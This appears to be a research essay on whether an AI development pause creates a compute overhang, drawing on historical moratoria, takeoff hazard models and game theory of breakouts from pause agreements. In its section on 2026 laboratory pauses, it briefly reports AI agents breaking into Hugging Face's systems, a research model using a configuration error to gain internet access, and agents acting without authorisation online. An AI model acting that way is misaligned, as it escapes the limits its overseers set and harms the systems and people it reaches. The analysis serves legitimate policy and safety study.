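In the example, algorithms improve by the same percentage every year, so a developer that loses a year of algorithmic progress is still behind long after the restart. In Gan's formula, the delay shrinks without any special effort because a lab with more compute does the same research faster.

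The evidence on research inputs doesn't settle which is right. In the AI Futures Model, ten times the experiment compute yields an estimated 2.5 times the effort, which implies that more experiments can speed up research. If so, a developer with a larger stock of chips should recover some of the lost ideas. If progress depends mainly on people's time, or on lessons from building each model in turn, more chips will help less and the delay will last longer.

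For a moderate case, though, the two methods give similar delays for capabilities due when the pause ends. In this case, the pause lasts two years, algorithms improve at half speed and chips at full speed, and the budget returns gradually as described above. A capability due on the day the pause ends would arrive about 11 months late in the example, not counting time for tests, and 9.7 months late by Gan's formula. For a capability due two years after the pause ends, the example gives a delay of about six months and the formula gives three.

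This agreement is partly a coincidence, because Gan's formula leaves out research during the pause and assumes very fast growth in compute, while the example includes some research and less growth in chips. Both assume that companies keep investing in better hardware during the two years. If investment and chip improvement stopped for the two years and then resumed at their old rates, Gan's formula would give a delay of 24 months. The example would give about 18 months, because researchers would still have made a year's worth of algorithmic progress during the pause.

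## What happened after other technologies were interrupted

Nobody has yet observed a long, general pause in AI, so these models can't be checked against one. Other technologies offer an indirect test, because wars, laws and voluntary agreements have stopped some of them for years at a time.

### The search for earlier cases

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. Some came from a database with 135 entries, most of them on a product's cost and output. The rest came from 21 case studies, which mostly tracked a technology's record performance. To count as an overhang, a case had to meet four conditions:

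- Progress followed a clear trend before it stopped.
- Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, stopped it.
- An important input kept improving in the meantime.
- Progress afterwards was faster than before and returned to the old trend, thanks to the better input.

No case met all four. The closest was the land speed record, which rose until the Second World War interrupted it in 1939. Engineers kept developing jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could rarely get one until after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and within about two years the record rose from 394 to 601 miles an hour. It still didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people spent much money on such cars, and AI Impacts thinks somebody would have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

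The graph for optical cables looks most like a pause followed by catch-up. But the pause had a technical cause, since one generation of cables needed three changes at once when most had needed only one. AI Impacts excluded the case because it isn't evidence of what happens when a government stops a technology.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, then lifted the ban completely. Industry in general became more efficient during those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers might have restarted with much lower costs. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable cost figures, but Americans drank less just after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

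These results are weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because only graphs with both an outside interruption and an improving input can test for catch-up. AI Impacts doesn't say how many graphs had both. If ten did and none showed catch-up, the true rate of catch-up could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If only five did, it could be as high as 45%.

AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. A ban can drive away investors and staff, and it reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Governments also rarely lift bans completely. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. If most bans last or leave strict rules behind, there are few cases of catch-up because developers rarely had the chance, and catch-up could still follow a pause that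 fully ended.

AI Impacts concludes that after an interruption, AI progress would be more likely to resume at a rate similar to or slower than before than to catch up. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that full catch-up should not be treated as the normal result of a pause.

### Fleets between the wars

In a discussion of the study, a reader pointed out that it had missed the limits on battleship building imposed by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and later agreements, which lasted until 1936. The study's author then examined the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The US fleet seemed to catch up after the limits ended, and perhaps the Italian fleet did too, but the other great powers' fleets didn't.

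A specialist in naval history persuaded the writer not to trust these figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Tonnage also depends mainly on how much a country chooses to spend on its navy. According to the specialist, US tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, but the country was at war for most of that time and would have built many ships anyway.

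Aircraft are the part of the story that most resembles an overhang. While the treaties limited ships, designers kept improving planes and the methods of launching them from carriers. When the United States began building carriers in large numbers, it could equip them with much better aircraft than it had in 1922. But the treaties had allowed some carriers, so navies were already using the better aircraft before the war.

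### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in early November 1958, without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
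| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

Nearly all nuclear weapons work except test explosions continued during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. The weapons laboratories kept designing weapons, which also preserved their know-how, and factories kept building warheads. The American stockpile tripled, from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to 22,200 in 1961. By the time testing resumed, both the United States and the Soviet Union had new designs ready to test.

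Whether the two countries caught up depends on which year's testing rate is used as the baseline. From 1959 to 1962 they carried out 244 tests, which is more than the 192 they would have carried out at the 1957 rate but far fewer than the 444 at the 1958 rate. The 1958 rate is unusually high because both countries hurried to finish tests before they stopped. AI developers who knew a pause was coming might also start their largest training runs early, which would make the pause look more effective than it was.

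The surge in nuclear tests after 1961 also had political causes. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin, and by 1962 they had reason to expect a treaty banning atmospheric tests, which they signed in 1963. The number of tests measures effort, so it can't show whether weapons became as good as they would have been without the moratorium.

The two countries resumed nuclear testing at very different speeds. The Soviet Union had prepared and carried out 59 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States began with a few small underground tests and didn't start its main series until April 1962. Both had stopped for almost the same time, so the length of a pause alone is a poor guide to how fast a country or company can restart.

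### Two moratoria in biology

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking biologists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The letter covered only some kinds of experiments, such as adding genes for toxins to bacteria, though AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. The committee couldn't enforce its request, yet researchers followed it. In February 1975 the Asilomar Conference replaced the moratorium with guidelines that still prohibited some experiments and set precautions for others.

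Biologists kept working on the permitted experiments during those seven months, and their methods for cutting and joining DNA kept improving. The field then grew quickly, and by 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. It is hard to tell whether this was catch-up, because biologists had first joined DNA from different organisms only in 1972 and the field had no established trend to return to. It might have grown just as fast without a moratorium. According to AI Impacts, the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

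Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest projects.

Reading and writing genes became cheaper during those three years, and new gene-editing tools spread through biology, so researchers could restart with better tools. But there was no obvious burst of new work, and by early 2019 the government had approved only two influenza projects under the new review. This is only weak evidence against catch-up, because no good count of experiments exists for the years before and after the pause. In May 2025 the government again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

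### Whether AI is different because it depends on compute

These cases may be a poor guide to AI, according to the AI Impacts reader who expected compute to keep getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on compute.

The land speed record supports this argument. Its main input came from a much larger industry, and it is the only case in the study where progress was faster after an outside interruption. But gain-of-function research also had inputs that improved for other reasons, and better tools didn't help researchers who couldn't get funding or approval. An improving input seems necessary for this kind of catch-up, but it isn't enough.

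AI chips also depend more on AI than jet engines did on racing cars, since nearly all of Nvidia's revenue now comes from AI. The argument fits AI much better before 2012, when Nvidia's graphics chips were mainly for computer games.

### Neural networks before and after 2012

Researchers knew how to train neural networks in the 1980s, but many preferred other methods in the following decades. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Three researchers at the University of Toronto had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for games.

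*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of more than a hundred notable systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with hardware progress, and about every six months from the early 2010s.

This is the closest case to a compute overhang in AI itself. Cheap, powerful chips existed before most AI researchers used them, and computation grew much faster once they did. But no outside event had stopped the field, so it doesn't meet AI Impacts' conditions. There are also at least three other explanations for the faster growth:

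- **Data.** AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images. The contest that supplied them began only in 2010, and earlier researchers with the same chips would have had much less to train on.
- **Methods.** AlexNet used recent improvements that made large networks easier to train. Without them, extra computation might have helped less.
- **Money.** AlexNet's success persuaded companies that larger networks were worth paying for.

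Higher spending best explains why the boom lasted so long. If developers had only been using up a backlog of hardware, growth in training compute should have returned to the old rate once the backlog was gone, but it stayed high for more than a decade. At four times a year, training compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. Price-performance growth of 1.35 times a year accounts for a factor of only 20, and larger budgets and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 50,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls increasing compute the field's "dominant strategy of the past decade".

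The years before 2010 support the same conclusion. Training compute was already growing about as fast as hardware improved, so researchers were using better chips as they arrived, but they were spending much less on training than companies later would.

A restart after a pause would differ from 2012 in two ways. Developers would already know that larger training runs work, so they wouldn't need a result like AlexNet to persuade investors, which favours faster catch-up. But they would have much less room to raise their budgets. In 2012, buying ten times as many chips as AlexNet used cost a few thousand dollars, while a tenfold increase in a frontier developer's chips today would cost many billions.

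### The laboratory pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model was built on OpenAI's largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs. The runs OpenAI had held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the release isn't evidence of catch-up.

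OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October.

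On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Anthropic also halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 9 November it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding and reasoning, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

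Anthropic later delayed a different stage, the initial training of a new base model, by more than a month (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). This may be the same delay. The announced delay moves the start of training from November to January, and Anthropic may extend it. Smaller research projects are continuing, so its effect on later models isn't yet known.

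These pauses were too short for much of an overhang to build up. At Epoch AI's median rates for chips and algorithms, a dollar buys about 4% more effective compute after 11 days and 17% more after six weeks, compared with 16 times as much after two years. A company that restarted after 11 days had almost nothing to catch up on, whichever model of catch-up is right.

The interruptions were also partial. Most employees stayed, some research continued and customers kept paying for existing models. A general pause lasting years would test whether researchers return, whether chip makers keep investing and whether algorithms improve without large runs, none of which became a serious problem in a few weeks.

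Each company paused alone, so its suppliers could also keep selling to its rivals, and it could learn from what those rivals released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that pauses alone can therefore copy ideas its rivals have already proven, but it couldn't catch up this way if every developer paused, because no rival would be ahead.

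Release dates can't reveal the delay either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have taken 64 days without the delay. Companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons and can shorten testing or drop features to keep to a schedule.

The August pause left OpenAI with a new monitoring system, which the company measured as using roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, it would cancel out more than two months of growth at 2.6 times a year, which is longer than the pause lasted. It applies to only part of OpenAI's compute, so the actual effect is smaller, but it continues after training has resumed. As with recombinant DNA, the rules that follow a pause may slow work for longer than the pause did.

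## Whether progress after a pause is faster and more dangerous

People who say a pause would backfire claim both that AI would improve faster afterward than it would have without a pause, and that this would be worse than never pausing. The evidence so far mostly concerns speed. In Gan's model, for example, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes only about 11 months after a 12-month pause, because the lab restarts with four times as much compute. But a faster takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous, and in some versions of the same model it is safer.

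### Why faster progress might be worse

Developers learn many of a model's faults only after people start using it. If new models arrive faster, developers have less time to find those faults before they build something stronger. Some developers also plan to use each generation of AI to supervise the next, which is harder if the next one arrives within weeks. Lawmakers, employers and the people who defend computer networks need time to adjust too.

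Development could also resume with far more AIs doing research, since the chips added during the pause could run more copies of the first highly capable model.

As Gan notes, Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Bostrom adds that the world would have missed the chance to learn from weaker AI systems. A pause would also prolong people's exposure to the dangers of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

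Even if progress catches up completely after a pause, no capability arrives earlier than it would have without the pause. People therefore have at least as much time before each level of capability, but less time between one level and the next. The case against pausing assumes that a month spent with nearly dangerous AI is worth much more than a month spent with today's AI.

### Davidson's estimate of the speed

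In July 2026, Tom Davidson calculated how large the effect could be in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is an AI Futures Project proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would stop software progress just before a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Meanwhile, they would keep building chips, which could help make AI safer. Davidson asks what would happen if the deal collapsed:

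1. From 2030 to 2033, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year. After three years it has grown by a factor of 10^2.1, or roughly 100.
2. By 2040, compute has had one more year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. This adds another factor of 10^1.9, again roughly 100.
3. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 5² = 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it 5⁴ = 625 times as fast.
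4. An explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks if the deal collapses in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapses in 2040.

Davidson adds that unused algorithms would also build up. Under Plan A, companies could study new methods but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once.

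Davidson credits the factor of five to the AI Futures Project and doesn't derive it. Two of the group's other estimates imply that ten times as much experiment compute yields 2.5 times the research effort, and that ten times as much coding labour yields another 1.4 to 1.7 times. If the two effects multiply, the total is 3.5 to 4.3. This leaves out any benefit from having more AI researchers to choose experiments, so a factor of five is plausible. Gan assumes 3.2. The factor would be ten if ten times as many researchers and experiments produced ten times as much progress, with no duplicated work.

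The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Year-long explosion after 100 times the compute | Year-long explosion after 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 months | 9 days |
| 3.2 | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 10 | 4 days | Under an hour |

The 2033 estimate is reasonably robust, since even the lowest factor shortens the year to two months. The 2040 estimate is much weaker, and it also doesn't account for the parts of a training run that have to happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit on training runs implies that no number of chips could finish a run larger than about 2.4 × 10^27 operations in one day. That is only about five times the size of Grok 4's training run, though the limit is very rough. An explosion that lasted less than a day would have to rely mostly on small training runs or on improvements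 that need no retraining.

Compute also grows unusually fast under Plan A. At the recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it would grow about sevenfold during a two-year pause, making the explosion roughly four times as fast. If the pause also stopped compute growth, there would be no speed-up from extra chips.

### Why it matters which input stops

The effect on speed also depends on whether a pause stops progress in software, hardware or both. In Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability on a logarithmic scale is the sum of training spending, hardware price-performance and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed level. Because each input can improve only so far, the total improvement still available then is fixed too. If hardware has contributed more by that point, software has contributed less and has more room left to improve.

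Takeoff is faster when the remaining gains are in software rather than hardware, because AI researchers can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build a supercomputer. If a pause stops software research while chips and budgets grow, takeoff starts later but with more software improvements still to be made.

A larger training budget also lets a developer run more AI researchers. Riché assumes that a developer with 100 times the budget trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. The training cluster can then run ten times as many copies of the finished model. Because of diminishing returns, these copies do about three times as much research.

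Riché simulated faster spending before takeoff rather than a pause, but argues that a pause in software would have a similar effect. When developers used up the room for higher spending three times as fast, the maximum takeoff speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. In a version that included the extra copies, it rose from 24 to 52.

These are speeds at a single moment, and Riché chose several of the inputs arbitrarily, so only the direction of the change is informative. A commenter pointed out that the model treats the room for higher spending as fixed, although that room grows as the world makes more AI chips. The model supports the critics only for pauses that stop software more than hardware and spending. If all three stopped and later resumed together, takeoff would begin with the same mix of inputs and reach the same maximum speed.

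### Danger per month and danger per step

Researchers need an account of where the danger comes from before they can say whether a faster takeoff is riskier. Gan uses a distinction that Bostrom drew in 2014:

- **State hazard** is the danger per month of having AI at a given level of capability. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against their intentions.
- **Step hazard** is the danger per unit of progress. Each stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows, however long it took to build.

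Let F be capability, h(F) the state hazard and k(F) the step hazard. With no pauses and no progress in safety, the cumulative hazard over a takeoff is

H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If developers move twice as fast, they spend half as long at each level, and the state hazard halves. The step hazard stays the same, because they still take every step. On this accounting, faster progress can only reduce the total danger.

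The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, the risk of human extinction depends on the level of technology. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress, but if it does fall, people are safer passing through the dangerous period quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning the world to 1924 would lower some risks at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. A later version (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

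The 2024 result from Trammell and Aschenbrenner is weaker evidence about an AI pause than it seems, because it holds only if every technology speeds up together. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on their own schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technology can make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. An AI pause that lets defences and laws keep improving would be closer to this example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but governments would have little time to do this in a takeoff that lasted weeks.

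### How a pause can lower risk without any safety progress

Gan applies the two kinds of hazard to an 18-month takeoff, starting from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. That chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which Gan splits equally between state hazard and step hazard. Both rise steeply with capability, so three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

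Now suppose that safety research achieves nothing, and the lab pauses for the first 12 months:

- Waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 ≈ 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. This is small because the first model isn't very dangerous.
- After the restart, the lab has more compute and moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This removes 0.201.
- The step hazard doesn't change.

The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70.3%. The improvement comes entirely from the overhang, because if compute didn't grow during the pause, the lab would gain no speed and would only add the danger of waiting.

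A later pause raises the risk instead, because the lab has a more dangerous model while it waits. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8, and by 7.7 points if it starts in month 15. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months, a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and a pause raises the risk if it starts after month 30.

Slowing down throughout the takeoff does worse than pausing early. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute, instead of the usual 50%, makes the takeoff last 30 months. If safety research still achieves nothing, this raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

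The benefit of an early pause depends on the first model being much safer than the last. In the scenario, the monthly state hazard rises about 250-fold during takeoff. If the hazard were the same at every level, any pause would raise the total risk, because the lab would take longer to finish. The benefit is also smaller if the default risk is lower: with a 10% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the same equations give a reduction of about 1.2 percentage points.

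### What changes if danger grows faster than speed

So far, we have assumed that each step is equally dangerous at any speed, so a lab that takes twice as many steps in a month runs twice the risk that month. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an exception in a 2026 version of their work, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They say faster growth increases the risk from taking new steps if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Gan says the same condition could make catch-up after a pause more dangerous.

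There are good reasons to expect very fast progress after a pause to be more dangerous. Some tests take a fixed number of days, and people can examine only so many results at once. If a lab builds models twice as fast with the same staff, each model gets about half as much human attention. A team that is still dealing with one failure may also miss the next.

The following table extends Gan's equations to show how strong the effect would have to be. It starts from a 75% risk and again assumes that safety research achieves nothing. The last column applies the same hazards to Davidson's 25-fold speed-up after a three-year pause. The figures are illustrative.

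| Monthly step hazard when speed doubles | Change in risk after an early 12-month pause | Change in risk after a three-year pause and a 25-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high (proportional) | −4.7 points | −20 points |
| 2.4 times as high | −2.9 points | +6 points |
| 2.8 times as high | −1.1 points | +22 points |
| 4 times as high | +2.7 points | +25 points |

After the 12-month pause, the lab moves through each level 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before. Pausing becomes harmful only if doubling the speed multiplies the monthly step hazard by more than about 3.1. With a 25-fold speed-up, pausing becomes harmful at a much smaller departure from proportionality between hazard and speed.

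Nobody has measured how danger depends on the speed of AI progress, but it seems unlikely that people could supervise a two-week takeoff as well as a year-long one. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause during which chips accumulate than against a pause of a year or less.

### What safety research could achieve in the time gained

The table leaves out the main reason for pausing, which is to make later models safer. Gan models safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the danger of every later model. If a month of pausing removes a fraction m of the danger still ahead (A), while keeping the current model for that month costs w, the pause is worthwhile when

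m × A > w

Ignoring catch-up, the benefit at the start of the takeoff (m × A, about 0.119) is roughly fifty times the cost (w, 0.00235). By month 16 the cost exceeds the benefit, because the current model is dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to protect.

With catch-up included, a 12-month pause near the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 20% if the lab moves its research compute to safety work. Even if safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk falls by about 21 points. These reductions are far larger than the 4.7 points from faster catch-up alone, but they depend on how useful safety research is, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan used this estimate to derive a figure for safety research, assuming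 that such a regime would work like a 12-month pause.

Safety knowledge could also offset the worst case in the table, the 25-fold speed-up with a strong penalty for speed. Research during the three-year pause would have to remove about 10% of the remaining danger every month to bring the risk back to 75%. That figure accounts for the safety research that a two-week takeoff would leave no time for. In Gan's scenario, a lab's usual safety effort removes only about 8% a month, but moving the lab's research compute to safety would raise this to about 17%. A pause that stopped safety research too would therefore be much harder to defend.

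However, knowledge about today's models may not apply to later ones. Bostrom argues that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan finds that this matters only in some cases. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of early knowledge stops being useful, the best time for a 12-month pause is month 9. Pausing then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. The gain is small, and a lab that waits too long could already have a dangerous model when it pauses.

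### Whether racing on is safer

Even if a pause creates an overhang, continuing at full speed to avoid one has its own risks. In a supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that racing ahead for this reason "would be suicidal", since nobody is close to knowing how to make AI systems care about what their developers want. They don't think building more models as early as possible would solve this problem, because some of the work has to happen in sequence and takes time however many models there are to study.

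They also doubt that keeping all the hardware busy would prevent a sudden jump. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might discover algorithms that needed far fewer, and thousands of faster AIs could then run on the same hardware. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb, so efficiency has a lot of room to improve.

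This is a good reply to people who want to race, but it doesn't make a growing stock of chips harmless. If an AI found much more efficient algorithms after a pause, a larger stock could run more copies of that AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build much more hardware. That is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

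How much an overhang matters also depends on the danger without a pause. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times as fast can't make things much worse. But he also describes a world in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%. There, the extra chips could make an explosion possible.

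The same contrast appears under the assumptions in the bottom row of the table, where a 25-fold speed-up raises a 99% risk by less than one percentage point but raises a 10% risk to about 73%. People who think AI is likely to go well without a pause therefore have the most reason to worry about an overhang. Those who expect disaster have much less to lose from a faster takeoff and may reasonably accept that danger for a chance to make AI safer first.

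## Why the temptation to break a pause grows with time

The more chips and methods build up during a pause, the more one party can gain by secretly breaking it. A country that resumes after two years has more to work with than one that resumes after two months, so it gets ahead sooner and the others have less time to notice and respond.

Fear, as well as ambition, can lead a government to break a pause. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Davidson argues that late in the deal a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. A government that expects a rival to try this may resume first, even if it would prefer that nobody resumed.

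### How a follower catches up

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much time the others would have to respond. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models for 36 months, but both keep adding chips. As in Gan's earlier model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year.

A follower that secretly resumes makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion:

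follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, although it was only six months behind.

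Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project, and 81% is the diffusion share that makes them consistent. That share is sensitive to the size of the lead. In a simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

ChinaTalk offers a partial check on these estimates. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Following that work has saved them about seven months. If they saved that time over one year, diffusion provided about 58% of their progress, or about 29% if over two years. So the six-month lag looks reasonable, but the 81% estimate of diffusion's share may be too high.

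The 12-month catch-up time applies only to a breakout (a secret restart by one country) on the first day of the pause. While both countries comply, the capability gap between their models stays the same, but every month adds chips that a breakout could use. After a year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7.

The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Suppose inspectors promise to discover any breakout within a year, which is just fast enough at the start of the pause. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and the inspectors discover it ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before the discovery.

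### The price of deterrence

Whether either country would break the pause depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for full strategic control. The two countries split the 4 equally if they both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
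|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.6 |

When both pause, for example, the value is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race but would gain most by breaking out alone, so without monitoring both would race.

Monitoring can change this in three steps:

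1. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Restarting is a credible threat because waiting would leave that country with only 0.6. Let q be the chance of discovery in time. Complying pays if 2.5 is at least q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2, so q has to be at least 32%.
2. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month. Over a window of w months, q is 1 − e^(−m × w). To reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.
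3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5.

Together, these conditions require a window of at least 0.383 × 27 / 1.5 ≈ 6.9 months.

| Months of compliance | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying up to 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
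| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to break out, but a government that broke out anyway would still succeed about two times out of three. Even if each country spent its whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start, the chance of discovery in time would be only about 49%.

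### How much trust a pause needs

Racing also remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, because a country that expects the other to race does best by racing too. The payoffs can therefore show how confident a country must be that its rival will comply before it complies itself.

Suppose monitoring stays at 0.05 discoveries a month, slightly below the maximum the countries would accept, and the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. At the start, the follower does best by complying if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that the leader is complying. This threshold rises to 55% after six months and 76% after a year. By month 18, the follower does better by breaking out even if it is certain the leader is complying.

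These percentages depend on the invented payoffs, but the direction in which they change over time does not. The pause could survive a false rumour in its first month, but a similar rumour might end it a year later unless monitoring had improved.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The figures are Gan's, except those in the row for compute growing 2.6-fold a year, which come from refitting the same equations.

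| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Compute grows 2.6 times a year | About 26 |
| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
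| Follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | It can't start |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

The game's range ends at month 31.8. After that, a 36-month pause would be over before the follower could catch up, so the follower would gain little by breaking out.

The 25.5 depends on a rough shortcut. In Gan's simulation, a follower that does as much safety research as the leader reduces the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, lowering it to 6.8%. A joint pause is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, which makes breaking out less tempting and monitoring easier to justify. Cooperation can then survive with a window of 5.4 months.

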